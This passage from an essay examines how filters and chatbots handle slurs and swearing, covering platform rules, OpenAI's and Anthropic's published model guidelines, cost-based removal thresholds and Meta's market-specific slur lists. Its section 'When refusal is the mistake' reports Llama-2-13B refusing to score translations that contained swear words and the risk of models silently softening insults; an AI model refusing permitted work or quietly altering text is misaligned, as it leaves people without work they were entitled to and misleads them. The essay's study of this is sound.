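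Larger current models may well do better than Claude 4.5 Haiku. Testing them on the 300 posts from the American study would cost little, but the prompt would need to include the same assumption about the author that the annotators made.

### Would it help to know who is speaking?

The author's identity affects which posts annotators want reported, so information about the author seems likely to help a filter. The competition tested this by letting teams use authors' short profile biographies, which were available for the Italian and Spanish posts.

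The biographies mostly didn't help. Of the 24 systems scored both with and without them, 15 did worse with them, and the largest improvement was about 0.03. Several teams thought that biographies such as "Music lover" or "Madrid" only added noise. In one Spanish post, the author used a reclaimed slur to say they had woken up gayer than ever. Their biography listed only their profession, architect, and a town in Colombia.

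In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) had a language model guess from each post and biography whether the author was LGBTQ or an ally. They trained a second model to reproduce these guesses and combined it with an ordinary classifier. The combination scored lower than the classifier alone in both Italian (0.88 vs. 0.90) and Spanish (0.64 vs. 0.67), but neither difference was statistically significant.

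Even if the method worked, it would greatly reduce people's privacy. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge problems of consent, stereotyping and misclassification, and they used the guesses only to train their system, not to report on individuals. A platform that adopted the method would estimate the sexual orientation of millions of people who never volunteered it. In a country where gay sex is a crime, a leak of those estimates could put people in danger. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities for moderation because it supports surveillance.

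Asking users to declare their identity would remove the need to guess it, but anyone could lie, and people who keep their sexuality private would have to choose between disclosing it and having posts removed. A true declaration wouldn't settle whether a post was acceptable either, since annotators wanted a quarter of the posts with the n-word reported even when they supposed that the author was Black.

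Other context could help while intruding less on users' privacy. The annotators in the American study couldn't see the rest of the conversation or other people's reactions, but a platform already has both. If two people have exchanged friendly messages for months and the recipient answers a slur with a joke, the slur is probably not an attack, whatever group either of them belongs to. It is more likely to be an attack if the recipient blocks the sender. Using the thread around a public post reveals little that readers can't already see, but many people would object to software reading months of their private messages to judge one word.

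Reports from recipients require even less information, because the filter doesn't have to infer how they felt. But reports come only after the harm, and organized groups can report innocent posts in large numbers.

### Is it safer to block every slur?

A defender of word lists could accept all this and still conclude that platforms should block slurs. A filter can't identify who is speaking, and missing an attack may do more harm than blocking a greeting, because friends can choose another word but someone who has read a threat can't forget it. Attackers can also exploit exemptions.

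There is a good case for blocking a slur sent to a stranger with no other context. Missed attacks are also common. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that a typical Twitter user in 2022 saw a hateful tweet about every two days, and found that violent hate was no more likely to be removed than other hate.

But comparing one greeting with one attack is misleading because it ignores how common each is. Where most uses of slurs are friendly, as they may be on a forum for gay men, a strict filter could block dozens of greetings for each attack it stops. The harm from repeated mistakes also adds up. An interviewee in the American study described losing access to Facebook Marketplace, apparently because a profile contained the word "trans". Because the same communities suffer both kinds of error, platforms can't assume those communities would choose a strict filter.

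Platforms could also catch more attacks without blocking every slur. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that Twitter's failure came from how it allocated resources, not the limits of its technology. Classifiers could not reliably decide which tweets were hateful, but the 3.2% of tweets they scored highest included about half of all hateful tweets, so human reviewers could concentrate on those. For English, the researchers estimate that enough reviewers to prevent 80% of engagement with hateful tweets would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

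Chance and Chang also recommend human review for language whose meaning depends on the speaker. Reviewers don't know who is speaking either, and the annotators' low agreement suggests reviewers would often disagree. But a reviewer who can see the conversation can at least recognize a victim's report or an exchange between friends, and can leave a post up when the evidence is unclear. How much evidence a platform should require before removing a post depends on how it weighs the risk of removing harmless posts against the risk of leaving attacks up.

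## What do chatbots do when asked to swear, translate or explain a slur?

A moderator who finds a slur in a post has to judge words that somebody has already written. People also ask chatbots to write such words, and the same word can turn up in requests that have little else in common. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to:

- write a furious email to an airline with plenty of swearing in it
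- translate into French a wartime letter that complains about "the krauts"
- explain what "kraut" means and whether people still find it rude
- write a message calling a German neighbor a kraut

A word list that screened both requests and replies would catch all four. Only the last uses a slur to attack someone, though the first may offend the airline's staff. In the second and third, the user has already come across the word and wants help understanding it or passing on what someone else wrote.

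### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, and trains the models to follow it. Each rule has a level of authority, and nobody outside the company can override the highest rules. Developers, who build products on the models, can change some of the others, and users can change most of those too. The lowest rules are guidelines, which even a hint can override.

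The table shows how the rules that OpenAI published in 2025 apply to different requests.

| Request | OpenAI's rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Write something with swearing in it | Avoid swearing by default | Developers and users, even by a hint |
| Mock someone without using a slur | Avoid abuse by default | Developers and users, if they ask outright |
| Translate or classify a text the user supplies | Comply | Nobody |
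| Quote or explain a slur | Allowed in a critical, analytical or educational context | Nobody |
| Insult someone with a slur | Refuse | Nobody |

In February, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who hints that swearing is acceptable by asking the model to speak like a realistic pirate. The request overrides the guideline against swearing, even though the user hasn't mentioned it. OpenAI kept the example in the April version. Developers outrank users, so a company that makes a homework helper for children can forbid swearing. If a child then asks the model to talk like a pirate, it should do so without swearing.

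The rule against abuse is almost as easy to change. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) imagined a short, balding computer science professor who asks the model for a roast. The approved answer jokes about the professor's height and hairline, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) also uses a roast to show how a user's request can outrank one of OpenAI's weaker rules.

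A much stricter rule applies to slurs. The October version bars hateful content that targets protected groups, such as those defined by race, religion, sexual orientation or disability, and lists slurs as an example. If a user who taunts a gay schoolmate asks for new taunts, the model should decline, though it can offer to help with jokes that put nobody down.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, in 2024, had a fixed rule against "not safe for work" content, but discouraging hate was only a default, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. The fixed rule was probably broad enough to cover slurs. Still, separating swearing from slurs and making only the rule on slurs fixed is closer to how the public judges these words.

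OpenAI's line depends on whether a word targets a protected group, not on how severe it is, so it differs from the public's ranking. A model must not call anyone a kraut, but it can call someone a motherfucker if the user asks, even though New Zealanders find "motherfucker" as unacceptable as the r-word. The c-word is hard to place because it is part misogynistic insult and part expletive.

### Quoting, explaining and translating

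OpenAI's rule against hateful content allows the model to refer to such content in critical, analytical or educational contexts, as long as it doesn't endorse it. In one example from the October version, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", with an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer quotes an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s and explains that it dehumanizes people. OpenAI rejects an answer that gives the same quotation and its date without criticism.

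By analogy, a chatbot that explains a slur should say both what the word refers to and that it is insulting. Merriam-Webster's critics wanted roughly the same from the dictionary in 1998. This also helps language learners, who need to know how rude a word is before using it.

OpenAI has a separate rule that a model should translate, summarize, classify or correct text the user supplies, even if it would not normally write such text. OpenAI reasons that transforming the text adds very little risk because the user already has it, and lists content moderation and annotation as legitimate uses. The rule covers "restricted or sensitive content", which appears to include slurs, although OpenAI's example of a translation is a question about buying cannabis in Germany.

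When translating, the model may not add anything disallowed that wasn't in the original. This rule is hard to follow for slurs because two languages rarely have words of exactly the same force. The Polish students changed the harshness of the slurs they translated, presumably without meaning to. A model that does the same either adds abuse or hides some that was in the original.

OpenAI's argument also works better for some translations than for others. A translation helps a lot when someone has received an insult in Polish and wants to know what it says, and it harms nobody else. But if someone writes an insult in English and asks for it in Polish, the translation lets them abuse people they couldn't otherwise have reached. OpenAI replies that ordinary translation software would do it anyway. That is true, but it suggests only that a refusal makes little difference, not that the request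 is harmless.

OpenAI's rules leave some cases unclear. OpenAI allows erotica and gore in appropriate artistic contexts, but it doesn't mention art in its exception for hateful content. A novelist who wants realistic dialogue for a racist character would have to argue that the dialogue is a critical depiction. OpenAI doesn't mention reclaimed slurs in the exception either. A gay man who wants a birthday speech for his friends that uses the anti-gay f-slur affectionately isn't asking for anything hateful, but a cautious model could easily refuse because OpenAI lists slurs as hateful content.

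Researchers may also have trouble if they want 100 new sentences containing slurs to test a classifier. This request doesn't involve transforming existing text, and OpenAI writes that research doesn't justify supplying new disallowed material. But its rule on hateful content allows depictions for analysis, so two models could reasonably apply these rules differently.

### The 2026 revision, and Anthropic's approach

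OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their instructions. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the levels of authority fundamentally unchanged. The spec therefore probably still treats swearing and slurs differently.

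The change may matter more for swearing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules and added guidance on social norms and on using past chats. A model could now swear back at a user who always swears, or avoid "Jesus Christ" with one who has mentioned going to church. This would suit people's different standards better than one default, but the model could guess wrong, and users may not know why its language has changed.

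Mowshowitz quotes a new passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention the possible regret but should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. The model should presumably write the complaint to the airline, swearing included, and perhaps add that a calmer version might get a refund sooner.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The same is true of the 2025 examples about hateful content. Almost everyone already knows that a chatbot shouldn't help a bully, but it's harder to decide how it should respond to the novelist or the request for a birthday speech.

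Anthropic relies less on rules. The January 2026 version of its constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, has a short list of absolute prohibitions. The list covers extreme cases, such as helping to make weapons that could kill many people, and does not include slurs. Claude should avoid crude language by default, but users can change this by asking, unless the operator (the company whose product they are using) has forbidden such language. An operator cannot make Claude demean users in ways those users wouldn't want.

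That leaves most questions about slurs to the model's judgment. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and choose the best response overall. Most people who ask what "kraut" means have probably come across it in a war film or a book, and the few who want to use it learn little that would help them. A request for ten insulting messages to a German neighbor would come from a very different group of people.

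Judgment can handle the birthday speech better than a fixed rule can, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a refusal was a mistake, because there is often no rule to compare it with. OpenAI's translation rule is easier to check. If the model refuses to translate a user's letter because of one slur, it has broken the rule.

But neither document is evidence of what chatbots do. OpenAI admitted in February 2025 and again in October 2026 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

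### Is refusing to swear a success?

*SweEval* (2025), a benchmark designed with business use in mind, tests whether models resist instructions to swear, and complying lowers a model's score. Its prompts, in several languages, are requests for a piece of writing that includes a particular swear word. They vary in tone and cover both formal and informal settings.

This test suits a bank that doesn't want its chatbot to swear at customers, but it is less useful as a general test of safety, because the user asked for the swear word. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules, a model should normally do what the user asks, so a model that follows those rules well would do poorly on the test.

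A chatbot's response to a request for swearing should depend on the setting. A human assistant whose boss wanted "fuck" in a letter to a regulator would probably check that the boss was serious, but would have no reason to object to "congratulations, you lucky bastard" in a message to an old friend. A benchmark that varies formality could reward a model for distinguishing these cases, but not if it scores refusal as the correct answer in both.

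A single compliance rate also can't show whether a model distinguishes severe words from mild ones. Suppose a test has 80 prompts that ask for expletives and 20 that ask for slurs. A model that writes only the expletives complies 80% of the time, and one that writes only the slurs complies 20% of the time. Most people would consider the second model much worse, even though its lower compliance rate makes it look much safer. Separate rates for expletives and slurs would avoid this problem.

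Comparisons between languages are also hard to interpret. If a model writes more swear words in Hindi than in English, its developer may have trained it less carefully in Hindi, or the model may not have learned that the Hindi words are rude. Asking the model beforehand what each word means would help separate these explanations. If it hasn't learned a word, it needs more training in the language rather than more caution.

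### When refusal is the mistake

The opposite failure is refusing a harmless request because it contains an offensive word. Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2024) documented a case in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation*. They gave language models Chinese social media posts with Google Translate's English versions, and asked the models to score how well each translation preserved the original's emotion, from 0 (perfect) to −100.

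Llama-2-13B, a 2023 Meta model, only had to score existing translations of posts, not write or translate anything rude itself. It refused to assess 4.97% of the test set, or roughly 28 posts, because the originals contained swear words. Most of the words were interjections aimed at nobody. In one post, the writer had used too much detergent in the washing machine again, couldn't get rid of the foam and ended with "FUCK!"

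It also refused to score a translation of a complaint about a football match against Hong Kong. The writer had called the referee *hei*, which literally means "black" but here means crooked. Google had translated this as "the referee is so black", a bad mistake that the model should have marked down. Instead, it flagged the phrase as possibly racist and suggested "the referee is black" as a more neutral way to describe the referee's appearance, which would still turn an accusation of cheating into a remark about race.

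The 5% of posts that the model refused were not a random sample. Qian and colleagues were measuring how well translations convey emotion, and people often swear when they are angry. The researchers excluded the refused posts when calculating how closely the model's scores matched those of human experts. A company that used the model to check its translations of customer messages would likewise have no scores for some of the angriest ones.

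The researchers noticed that models from two Chinese companies, Yi and DeepSeek, usually scored such posts, while Llama and ChatGPT were more sensitive to words connected with discrimination and aggression. They add that this needs testing on more models. If the pattern holds, it suggests that the refusals came from how particular companies trained their models rather than from the difficulty of the task.

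A translation can leave out an insult without the reader noticing, whereas a refusal is visible. Qian and colleagues also describe a Chinese post containing *cao ni ma*, written with characters that mean "grass mud horse" but sound like "fuck your mother". People use this spelling to get past censors. Neither Google Translate nor the ChatGPT of March 2024 conveyed the insult or the anger, most likely because the systems didn't recognize the pun. A model that deliberately softened the language would produce a similar result. A moderator who doesn't read Chinese would see a harmless sentence and have no reason to ask for a second opinion.

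All these models are now old, and the leading models of late 2026 may not refuse as often. OpenAI's current approach explicitly favors translating and classifying text that users supply, including the kind of task that Llama-2-13B refused. But there is little public evidence on how current models translate or explain slurs, particularly in languages other than English. In their Southeast Asian tests, Ng and colleagues found that language models were weak on slang, so they may fail to recognize some slurs.

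Testing this would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take 50 slurs and 50 expletives in each of ten languages, have native speakers rate their severity, and put each word into the four requests that began this section. Native speakers would then record whether the model refused, softened the word without saying so, or explained it wrongly. The request to insult someone is essential because without it, a model that never refuses would get a perfect score.

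### Who pays for a refusal, and when caution is worth it

A chatbot's refusal barely affects someone who wants to call a neighbor a kraut, because they already know the word and can type it. Refusals do the most harm to people who can't do the task without help. For example, an immigrant who gets a threatening note in a language they read badly may need a translation before deciding whether to call the police. If the chatbot leaves out a slur, the police may not realize that the threat was racist.

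Moderators have a similar problem on a larger scale, since many deal with posts in languages they don't speak. OpenAI's rule covers a moderator who pastes in the text of a post but not one who pastes in only a link, because the model isn't allowed to fetch disallowed content for the user. Professional translators can usually work around a refusal, but doing so takes time. A softened translation of a court statement could do real damage. Teachers who want to discuss the language of a novel or a historical document may stop using the tool for that lesson.

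Language learners are the people most likely to use a slur by accident, like the foreign student in Bolinger's example. A clear explanation is the best way to prevent this, because a slur in a foreign language may not feel offensive to them.

There is still a good case for chatbots not swearing unless asked. Children use them, and a chatbot often can't tell how old a user is. Chatbots also have no equivalent of the watershed on British television. Not swearing by default protects children and barely inconveniences adults, who only have to ask. In August 2026 OpenAI added guidance on how chatbots should relate to teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes*, but the guidance did not cover bad language.

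Companies also worry about their reputations. OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as one of three goals in the February 2025 version. If a chatbot writes the n-word in a reasonable explanation of a court case, someone can post a screenshot that leaves out the user's question. This is a legitimate concern, particularly for an airline or a bank that never wanted its chatbot to discuss slurs, and such a company can restrict what its chatbot does. It is a weaker reason for a general-purpose chatbot to refuse, because a screenshot of it turning away a victim of racist abuse would look bad too.

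Some users will also lie about why they want something. A bully can claim to be a teacher, and a chatbot can write 200 different insults in the time it takes a person to write one. These are strong reasons for a chatbot not to write new abuse just because the user claims a good purpose, but they hardly apply to explaining a word or translating a letter, where the honest answer is much the same whoever asks.

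Even concern for children isn't always a reason to refuse. A ten-year-old who asks what the anti-gay f-slur means has probably just heard it at school. A chatbot can explain in two sentences, without repeating the word, that it is a cruel word for gay people, that the child shouldn't use it, and that it's a good idea to tell an adult if someone is using it to hurt people. If the chatbot refuses, the child will probably look the word up somewhere else or ask whoever said it.

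## How can a rule take account of severity, place and audience?

A chatbot can ask why a user wants a slur, but a website's filter usually has to act on a post as it stands. There is rarely enough information to be certain whether the post is an attack, so any rule will block some harmless posts or allow some attacks. A sensible rule therefore depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm each of these mistakes does.

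### Putting a cost on each mistake

Suppose a filter estimates that a post has a probability p of being an attack. Let C_miss be the harm done by leaving an attack up and C_over the harm done by removing an innocent post, and assume that correct decisions do no harm. Leaving the post up then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over. Removal is the better choice when

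(1 − p) × C_over < p × C_miss,

which is the same as

p > C_over / (C_over + C_miss).

The right-hand side is a threshold that depends on the word, whereas researchers often apply a threshold of 0.7 to every text. If missing an attack and removing an innocent post are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If missing an attack is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. If missing an attack is only a quarter as bad, it is 0.8.

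A site can also pay a person to review the post. In the invented example below, p is 0.4 for two posts, one with a slur and one with a mild expletive. A wrongful removal has a loss of 1, and a review, which always gives the right answer, has a loss of 0.3. Missing an attack has a loss of 20 for the slur and 0.25 for the expletive.

| Action | Cost for the slur | Cost for the mild expletive |
|---|---|---|
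| Leave the post up | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 |
| Remove it | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Send it for review | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The site should flag the slur for review and leave the expletive up, even though the two posts are equally likely to be attacks. With these values, review is the best choice for the slur whenever p is between 0.015 and 0.7. Review is never the best choice for the expletive, because leaving it up produces a loss of only 0.25 even if the post is certain to be an attack, which is less than the loss from review.

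The example overstates the benefit of human review, however. If reviewers get 10% of attacks and 10% of innocent posts wrong, the expected loss from reviewing the slur is 0.3 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.16, which is more than the loss from removing it unread. Review is worthwhile only if reviewers are wrong less than about 3.5% of the time, and people who label slurs disagree far more often than that. Telling reviewers to remove a post when in doubt would help. If they then missed only 1% of attacks but wrongly removed 20% of innocent posts, the expected loss from review would be 0.5, slightly less than from removal.

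The rule also needs p to be a real probability, so that about 40 of every 100 posts with an estimate of 0.4 are attacks. A classifier's score may not be. A site can check by labeling a sample of posts, which should be its own because p depends on the place. On a forum for gay men, the same greeting is less likely to be an attack than in replies to a stranger.

### Who sets the costs?

The costs in the example are not facts about the words. Somebody has to choose them, and the choice can reverse the decision.

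If the post with the slur appears on a forum where gay men often greet each other with the anti-gay f-slur, the members might rate the loss from a wrongful removal at 15 instead of 1, because removals interrupt their conversations and can get them suspended. Leaving the post up still has an expected loss of 8, but removing it now has an expected loss of 0.6 × 15 = 9. The threshold for removal rises from 0.05 to 0.43, so a forum with no reviewers should leave the post up. A forum with the reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time should flag the post instead of removing it unread, because review now has an expected loss of 2.

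A support group for victims of homophobic violence might weigh the harms very differently. If its members rated the harm of a missed attack at 200 and kept the harm of a wrongful removal at 1, the threshold would fall to about 0.005, and the group should remove almost every post with the slur. Both communities consist of people the word targets, so one pair of numbers from "the LGBTQ community" isn't enough.

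A company that counts only its own losses may choose a threshold that is bad for everyone. An offended advertiser can cancel a contract, while a user whose harmless post is removed will often only complain. C_over may then be close to zero for the company, which puts the threshold close to zero too.

### When masking helps

Masking a word in an innocent post does less harm than removal because readers still get the rest of the text. Suppose masking does 0.05 of harm when the post is innocent and halves the harm when the post is an attack. For the mild expletive in the first example, the expected harm of masking would be 0.4 × 0.125 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.08, slightly less than that of leaving the word alone. For the slur, it would be about 4, far more than that of removal. Masking is even less useful against slurs if the target can easily guess the word.

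Masking works best when readers know the word but would prefer not to see it, and many readers don't know it. Nozza and Hovy note that schools don't teach profanity, so people who learned English as a foreign language may not recognize a word with letters missing. They can't easily look it up, because searching requires the whole word. Both researchers are non-native English speakers and have had this problem themselves. They invite English speakers to try the German "F\*tz\*", a vulgar word for the female genitals.

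Their survey of 150 papers, from computational linguistics conferences and a 2021 workshop on online abuse, shows that even specialists mask words inconsistently. All of them used asterisks, but some replaced the first vowel and others two letters, while one paper printed "\*ucking". Another quoted the sentence "All you n\* and s\*", which is almost impossible to understand. One paper masked "pussy" as both "p\*ssy" and "pu\*\*y", and a reader could take the second for "putty". There were also typing errors such as "b\*itch", which a learner might mistake for an unfamiliar word.

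Papers often masked English words but printed offensive words from other languages in full. Nozza and Hovy suggest that researchers may find foreign words less hurtful, which fits the evidence that swearing often feels weaker in a second language. Native speakers who read those papers still feel the full force of the words. Their survey probably understates the problem, because Nozza and Hovy found papers mainly by searching for asterisks and hash signs, which a paper that masks nothing may not contain.

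Fewer than 20% of papers in the field carried a warning about offensive content, and most of those did not mask any of it. A warning lets readers decide whether to continue, but Nozza and Hovy argue that people who would rather not read slurs should still be able to research hate speech.

One group of researchers proposes replacing only the first vowel of an offensive word, or of the offensive part of a compound, which gives "f\*ck" and "sh\*t". Their free software, PROF, applies this rule to 203 words in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Native speakers checked the lists for the four languages other than English. PROF can also restore the original words, and it links most of them to a multilingual dictionary where readers can look up their meanings.

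The rule is easy to apply and keeps most words readable, but some remain ambiguous. "D\*ck" could be "duck", "dock" or "deck", and a learner may not know the word that fits the sentence. The dictionary link helps such a reader more than the choice of which letter to mask. A website could similarly let readers click on a masked word to reveal it.

Heavier masking can hide important information. If only the first letter of the n-word remains, readers can't tell it from the variant ending in -a, which people judge less harshly. A police officer reading a report of a threat, or a moderator deciding an appeal, needs the exact word. Masking meant to spare readers can also help abusers get past filters. Nozza and Hovy cite several studies in which language tools ignored masked words or treated them as unknown.

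### Filters with more than one setting

Some companies already treat swearing and slurs differently. Valve, which runs the PC games store Steam, introduced a chat filter in October 2020 with one list for strong profanity and another for slurs. According to How-To Geek, users can hide both, only slurs, or neither. No preset hides swearing but shows slurs, which fits the common view that slurs are worse, though not everyone shares it. Users who want something different can add words to a personal list or remove them from the filter.

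Valve's explanation, reproduced by Total Gaming Network, includes figures from a large sample of English game chat. Variants of "fuck" made up over 56% of the offensive words and variants of "shit" another 10%. A further 10% were "schoolyard" words that Valve decided not to filter, and the remaining 24% were other strong profanity and slurs. A player who hides only slurs will still see at least three-quarters of the offensive words, which is to be expected because the words people judge worst are not the ones they use most.

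Steam's defaults also depend on place and audience. The filter is on for messages from strangers and off for messages from friends. Valve's reasons, quoted by TechPowerUp, are that marginalized groups reclaim words and that friends often take strong language differently. This neatly avoids the problem of reclaimed slurs, because the software only has to check whether two people are friends on Steam, not whether either is gay or Black. Valve bans the display of both profanity and slurs in public places such as reviews and forums.

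Steam's filter gives other languages less protection. According to Valve's documentation for game developers, it loads word lists for the language the game is running in. If Steam has no list for that language, the text passes through unchanged. A Polish slur typed in an English-language game would presumably also get through unless it were on the English list. Filtering required by law applies whatever the user has chosen, according to the same documentation.

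Game developers can buy finer controls. Unity's *Chat filter settings* describes a tool with a separate severity level for each type of offense, so a game for adults can allow mild profanity while blocking every link. Roblox, a games platform popular with children, gives developers less freedom. Under its *Text filtering* rules, developers are responsible for filtering any text they display but don't fully control.

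YouTube has the most detailed public scale, and uses it to decide which videos can earn advertising money. A video that fails can stay on the site if it doesn't break other rules. The table summarizes the language rules in YouTube's *Advertiser-friendly content guidelines*.

| Words | In the video | In the title or thumbnail |
|---|---|---|
| "Hell" and "damn"; bleeped, masked or abbreviated swear words | Can earn | Can earn |
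| Moderate profanity, such as "shit" and "bitch" | Can earn, even if frequent | Little or no revenue |
| Stronger profanity, such as "fuck" | Can earn, but little or nothing if it is in most sentences | No revenue |
| Slurs and other "extreme profanity" | No revenue | No revenue |

YouTube is stricter about titles and thumbnails, presumably because people see them before deciding to watch. It is more lenient about music and stand-up comedy, where most swearing can earn revenue if it stays out of the title and thumbnail. A video with "fuck" in its title earns nothing, but it can earn the full amount if the word is written "f\*ck".

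Place makes no difference for slurs. YouTube says context matters in general, but its language rules contain no exception for a history video that quotes a slur, and creators have to consult a separate guideline on hateful content. The scale is also designed more for advertisers than for viewers. Google's *YouTube brand safety accreditation* explains that advertisers can choose stricter or looser categories of video, which differ partly in how strong and frequent the profanity is.

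YouTube dropped most of this ranking for about four months. In November 2022, according to its *Upcoming and recent ad guideline updates*, it began treating all profanity equally, except "hell" and "damn", which it stopped counting as profanity. A video with any swearing in its first seven seconds could then lose its advertising. In March 2023 YouTube again allowed words such as "shit" throughout a video and reduced the penalty for an early "fuck" from no revenue to limited revenue. In July 2025 it removed that penalty too. One company's reversal doesn't prove that every filter needs to rank words by severity.

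### What happens when each country has its own list

YouTube's examples are all English. Meta tries to handle local differences by keeping a separate list of slurs for each "market", a combination of language and country. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* explains that regional staff study how people use a word and collect at least 50 posts containing it, and that policy staff then decide whether to list it. The lists come with exceptions for people who use a slur about themselves, discuss it, report it or condemn it. If a reviewer lacks context and sees no sign of an exception, Meta tells them to treat the post as a violation, which is a low threshold under the cost rule.

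A random sample of 50 posts is enough to show a word's main use, but it can miss rarer ones. A harmless use that accounts for 2% of posts would be missing from about 36% of such samples. If the word appears in a million posts, 20,000 of them would be that harmless use.

Slur lists that differ by market also cause problems across borders. Meta sends posts to reviewers mainly by language and partly by country, and its software also flags a slur from one market's list when it appears in text in another language. Meta had earlier said that its ban on slurs was global but that it designated slurs market by market. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions and can overrule them, found this confusing because it was unclear whether a word listed in one market was banned everywhere.

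#### Two opposite mistakes

The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* concerns a word that Meta should not have listed as a slur. Meta added "tugeges" to its list in January 2024, defining it as the r-word followed by "Kikuyu", the name of Kenya's largest ethnic group. About a year later, a Facebook user wrote that a politician's statement was meant for "tugeges", meaning the politician's supporters. Meta's software removed the comment and penalized the account. The user appealed, and a human reviewer upheld the removal.

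The Board found that many Kenyans now use the word for anyone who votes without thinking, whatever their ethnic group. It accepted that the word might have qualified as a slur around the 2022 election. Kenya's social cohesion agency had called it hurtful and dehumanizing but didn't treat it as hate speech. Meta took the word off the list in July 2025, after the Board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after its author posted it. Human review didn't help because the reviewer applied the same faulty list as the software.

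Meta's concern about Kenya was reasonable. Violence after the disputed 2007 election killed about 1,200 people, and hate speech was one of the causes. Meta has relied less on automatic removal of hateful posts since January 2025, but is keeping it in Kenya until after the 2027 election. An election can make a missed attack more harmful, but it also makes deleting a political argument more harmful. If both harms grow fivefold, the threshold for removal stays the same. Every mistake then does five times as much harm, so the best response is to spend more on accurate review rather than to remove more posts.

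Most of the Oversight Board thought Meta made the opposite mistake in Poland. *Murzyn* is a traditional Polish word for a Black person. Meta considered adding it to its Polish slur list in 2023 but decided not to, because the word was historically neutral and a filter might also catch similar words. A far-right alliance then used it in an anti-immigration meme that drew about 170,000 views. In *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), the Board's majority ruled that the word is a slur and that Meta should remove the meme and add the word to the list. The majority gave particular weight to the view of Black people in Poland that the word is harmful. It also noted that the Polish Language Council had advised against using the word in public since 2020.

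A minority of the Board answered that a word can be offensive without being bad enough to ban. The dispute was about harm as well as the word's meaning. Meta stressed the innocent posts it might remove, while the majority stressed the harm to Black people. Meta responded in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025) that it had started reassessing the word and would consult outside groups earlier in its yearly audits.

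The Board was right to insist on consultation in both cases, but consultation has to be frequent. The Kenyan word had changed its meaning within a few years. Meta says it audits its lists every year, although it told the Board that the frequency depends on its resources.

#### Exceptions that reviewers don't apply

Even a good list fails if nobody applies its exceptions. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five posts that the company removed and then restored after the Board asked about them. In one, a drag queen in Greece used a Greek slur for gay men about themselves. In another, a Turkish speaker walking through Berlin did the same with a Turkish slur. A third was a video about a 19th-century Indian revolutionary whose surname is also a caste slur. Meta's written policy allowed all five. The Board picks its cases, so they don't show how often Meta removes posts that its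 policy allows.

The language of reviewers' instructions may contribute to mistakes. In 2022 Meta wrongly removed a post that listed Arabic insults for effeminate men in order to reclaim them, and the Oversight Board recommended translating the internal guidance into Arabic. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures* says the company declined because all its reviewers are fluent in English and translations could lag behind frequent changes. Keeping the guidance in English makes the rules consistent, but reviewers must use it to judge fine shades of insult in another language.

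#### "Kalar" in Myanmar

A well-known failure of a local rule began in 2017, when Facebook, under pressure to act against hate speech, started removing posts in Myanmar that contained *kalar*. The word traditionally refers to people of Indian origin, but nationalists were using it as an insult for Muslims.

But the same syllables appear in ordinary Burmese words. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) cites *kalar pae*, a split pea or chickpea. EFF's *Who Owns a Word?* reports that Facebook suspended a user for joking about eating bean soup in a chair, because the Burmese words for the soup and the chair both contain *kalar*. In Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*, another user said they could not post for 24 hours after writing only that Facebook was deleting posts with the word.

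This is the Scunthorpe problem in another script, and it is harder to fix because Burmese writers don't normally put a space between every word, so a filter can't simply match whole words. It could still have used a list of exceptions. AccelByte's *Chat profanity filters* describes one that lets a game block "ass" without blocking "mass". Native speakers could have quickly listed the words for peas and chairs. Such a list would not have helped the user who was discussing the ban, because that post contained the banned word itself.

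The mistake also made it harder to find real attacks. According to WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*, angry users blamed the local technology groups that had been helping Facebook identify dangerous posts. A wrongful removal can therefore also drive away the people whose help a company needs.

Online hate campaigns in Myanmar contributed to atrocities against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) monitored three platforms for a year and found 612 hateful posts serious enough to justify restriction. It warns that Facebook's reduced moderation could bring back the earlier climate of hate. Facebook's experience with *kalar* is therefore a reason to moderate Burmese more skillfully rather than to stop moderating it.

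### Who should decide?

There are four main answers, and each works better for some words than for others.

**One global list** would be predictable and easy to check. If it held only a few words that are severe almost everywhere they are known, it might do little damage. But the same spelling can mean different things in different languages. *Slut* is Swedish for "end" and appears at the close of many Swedish stories, so an English list would block it there. A longer list would also impose one country's ranking of severity on the rest, and if English speakers wrote it, it would probably omit most slurs in smaller languages.

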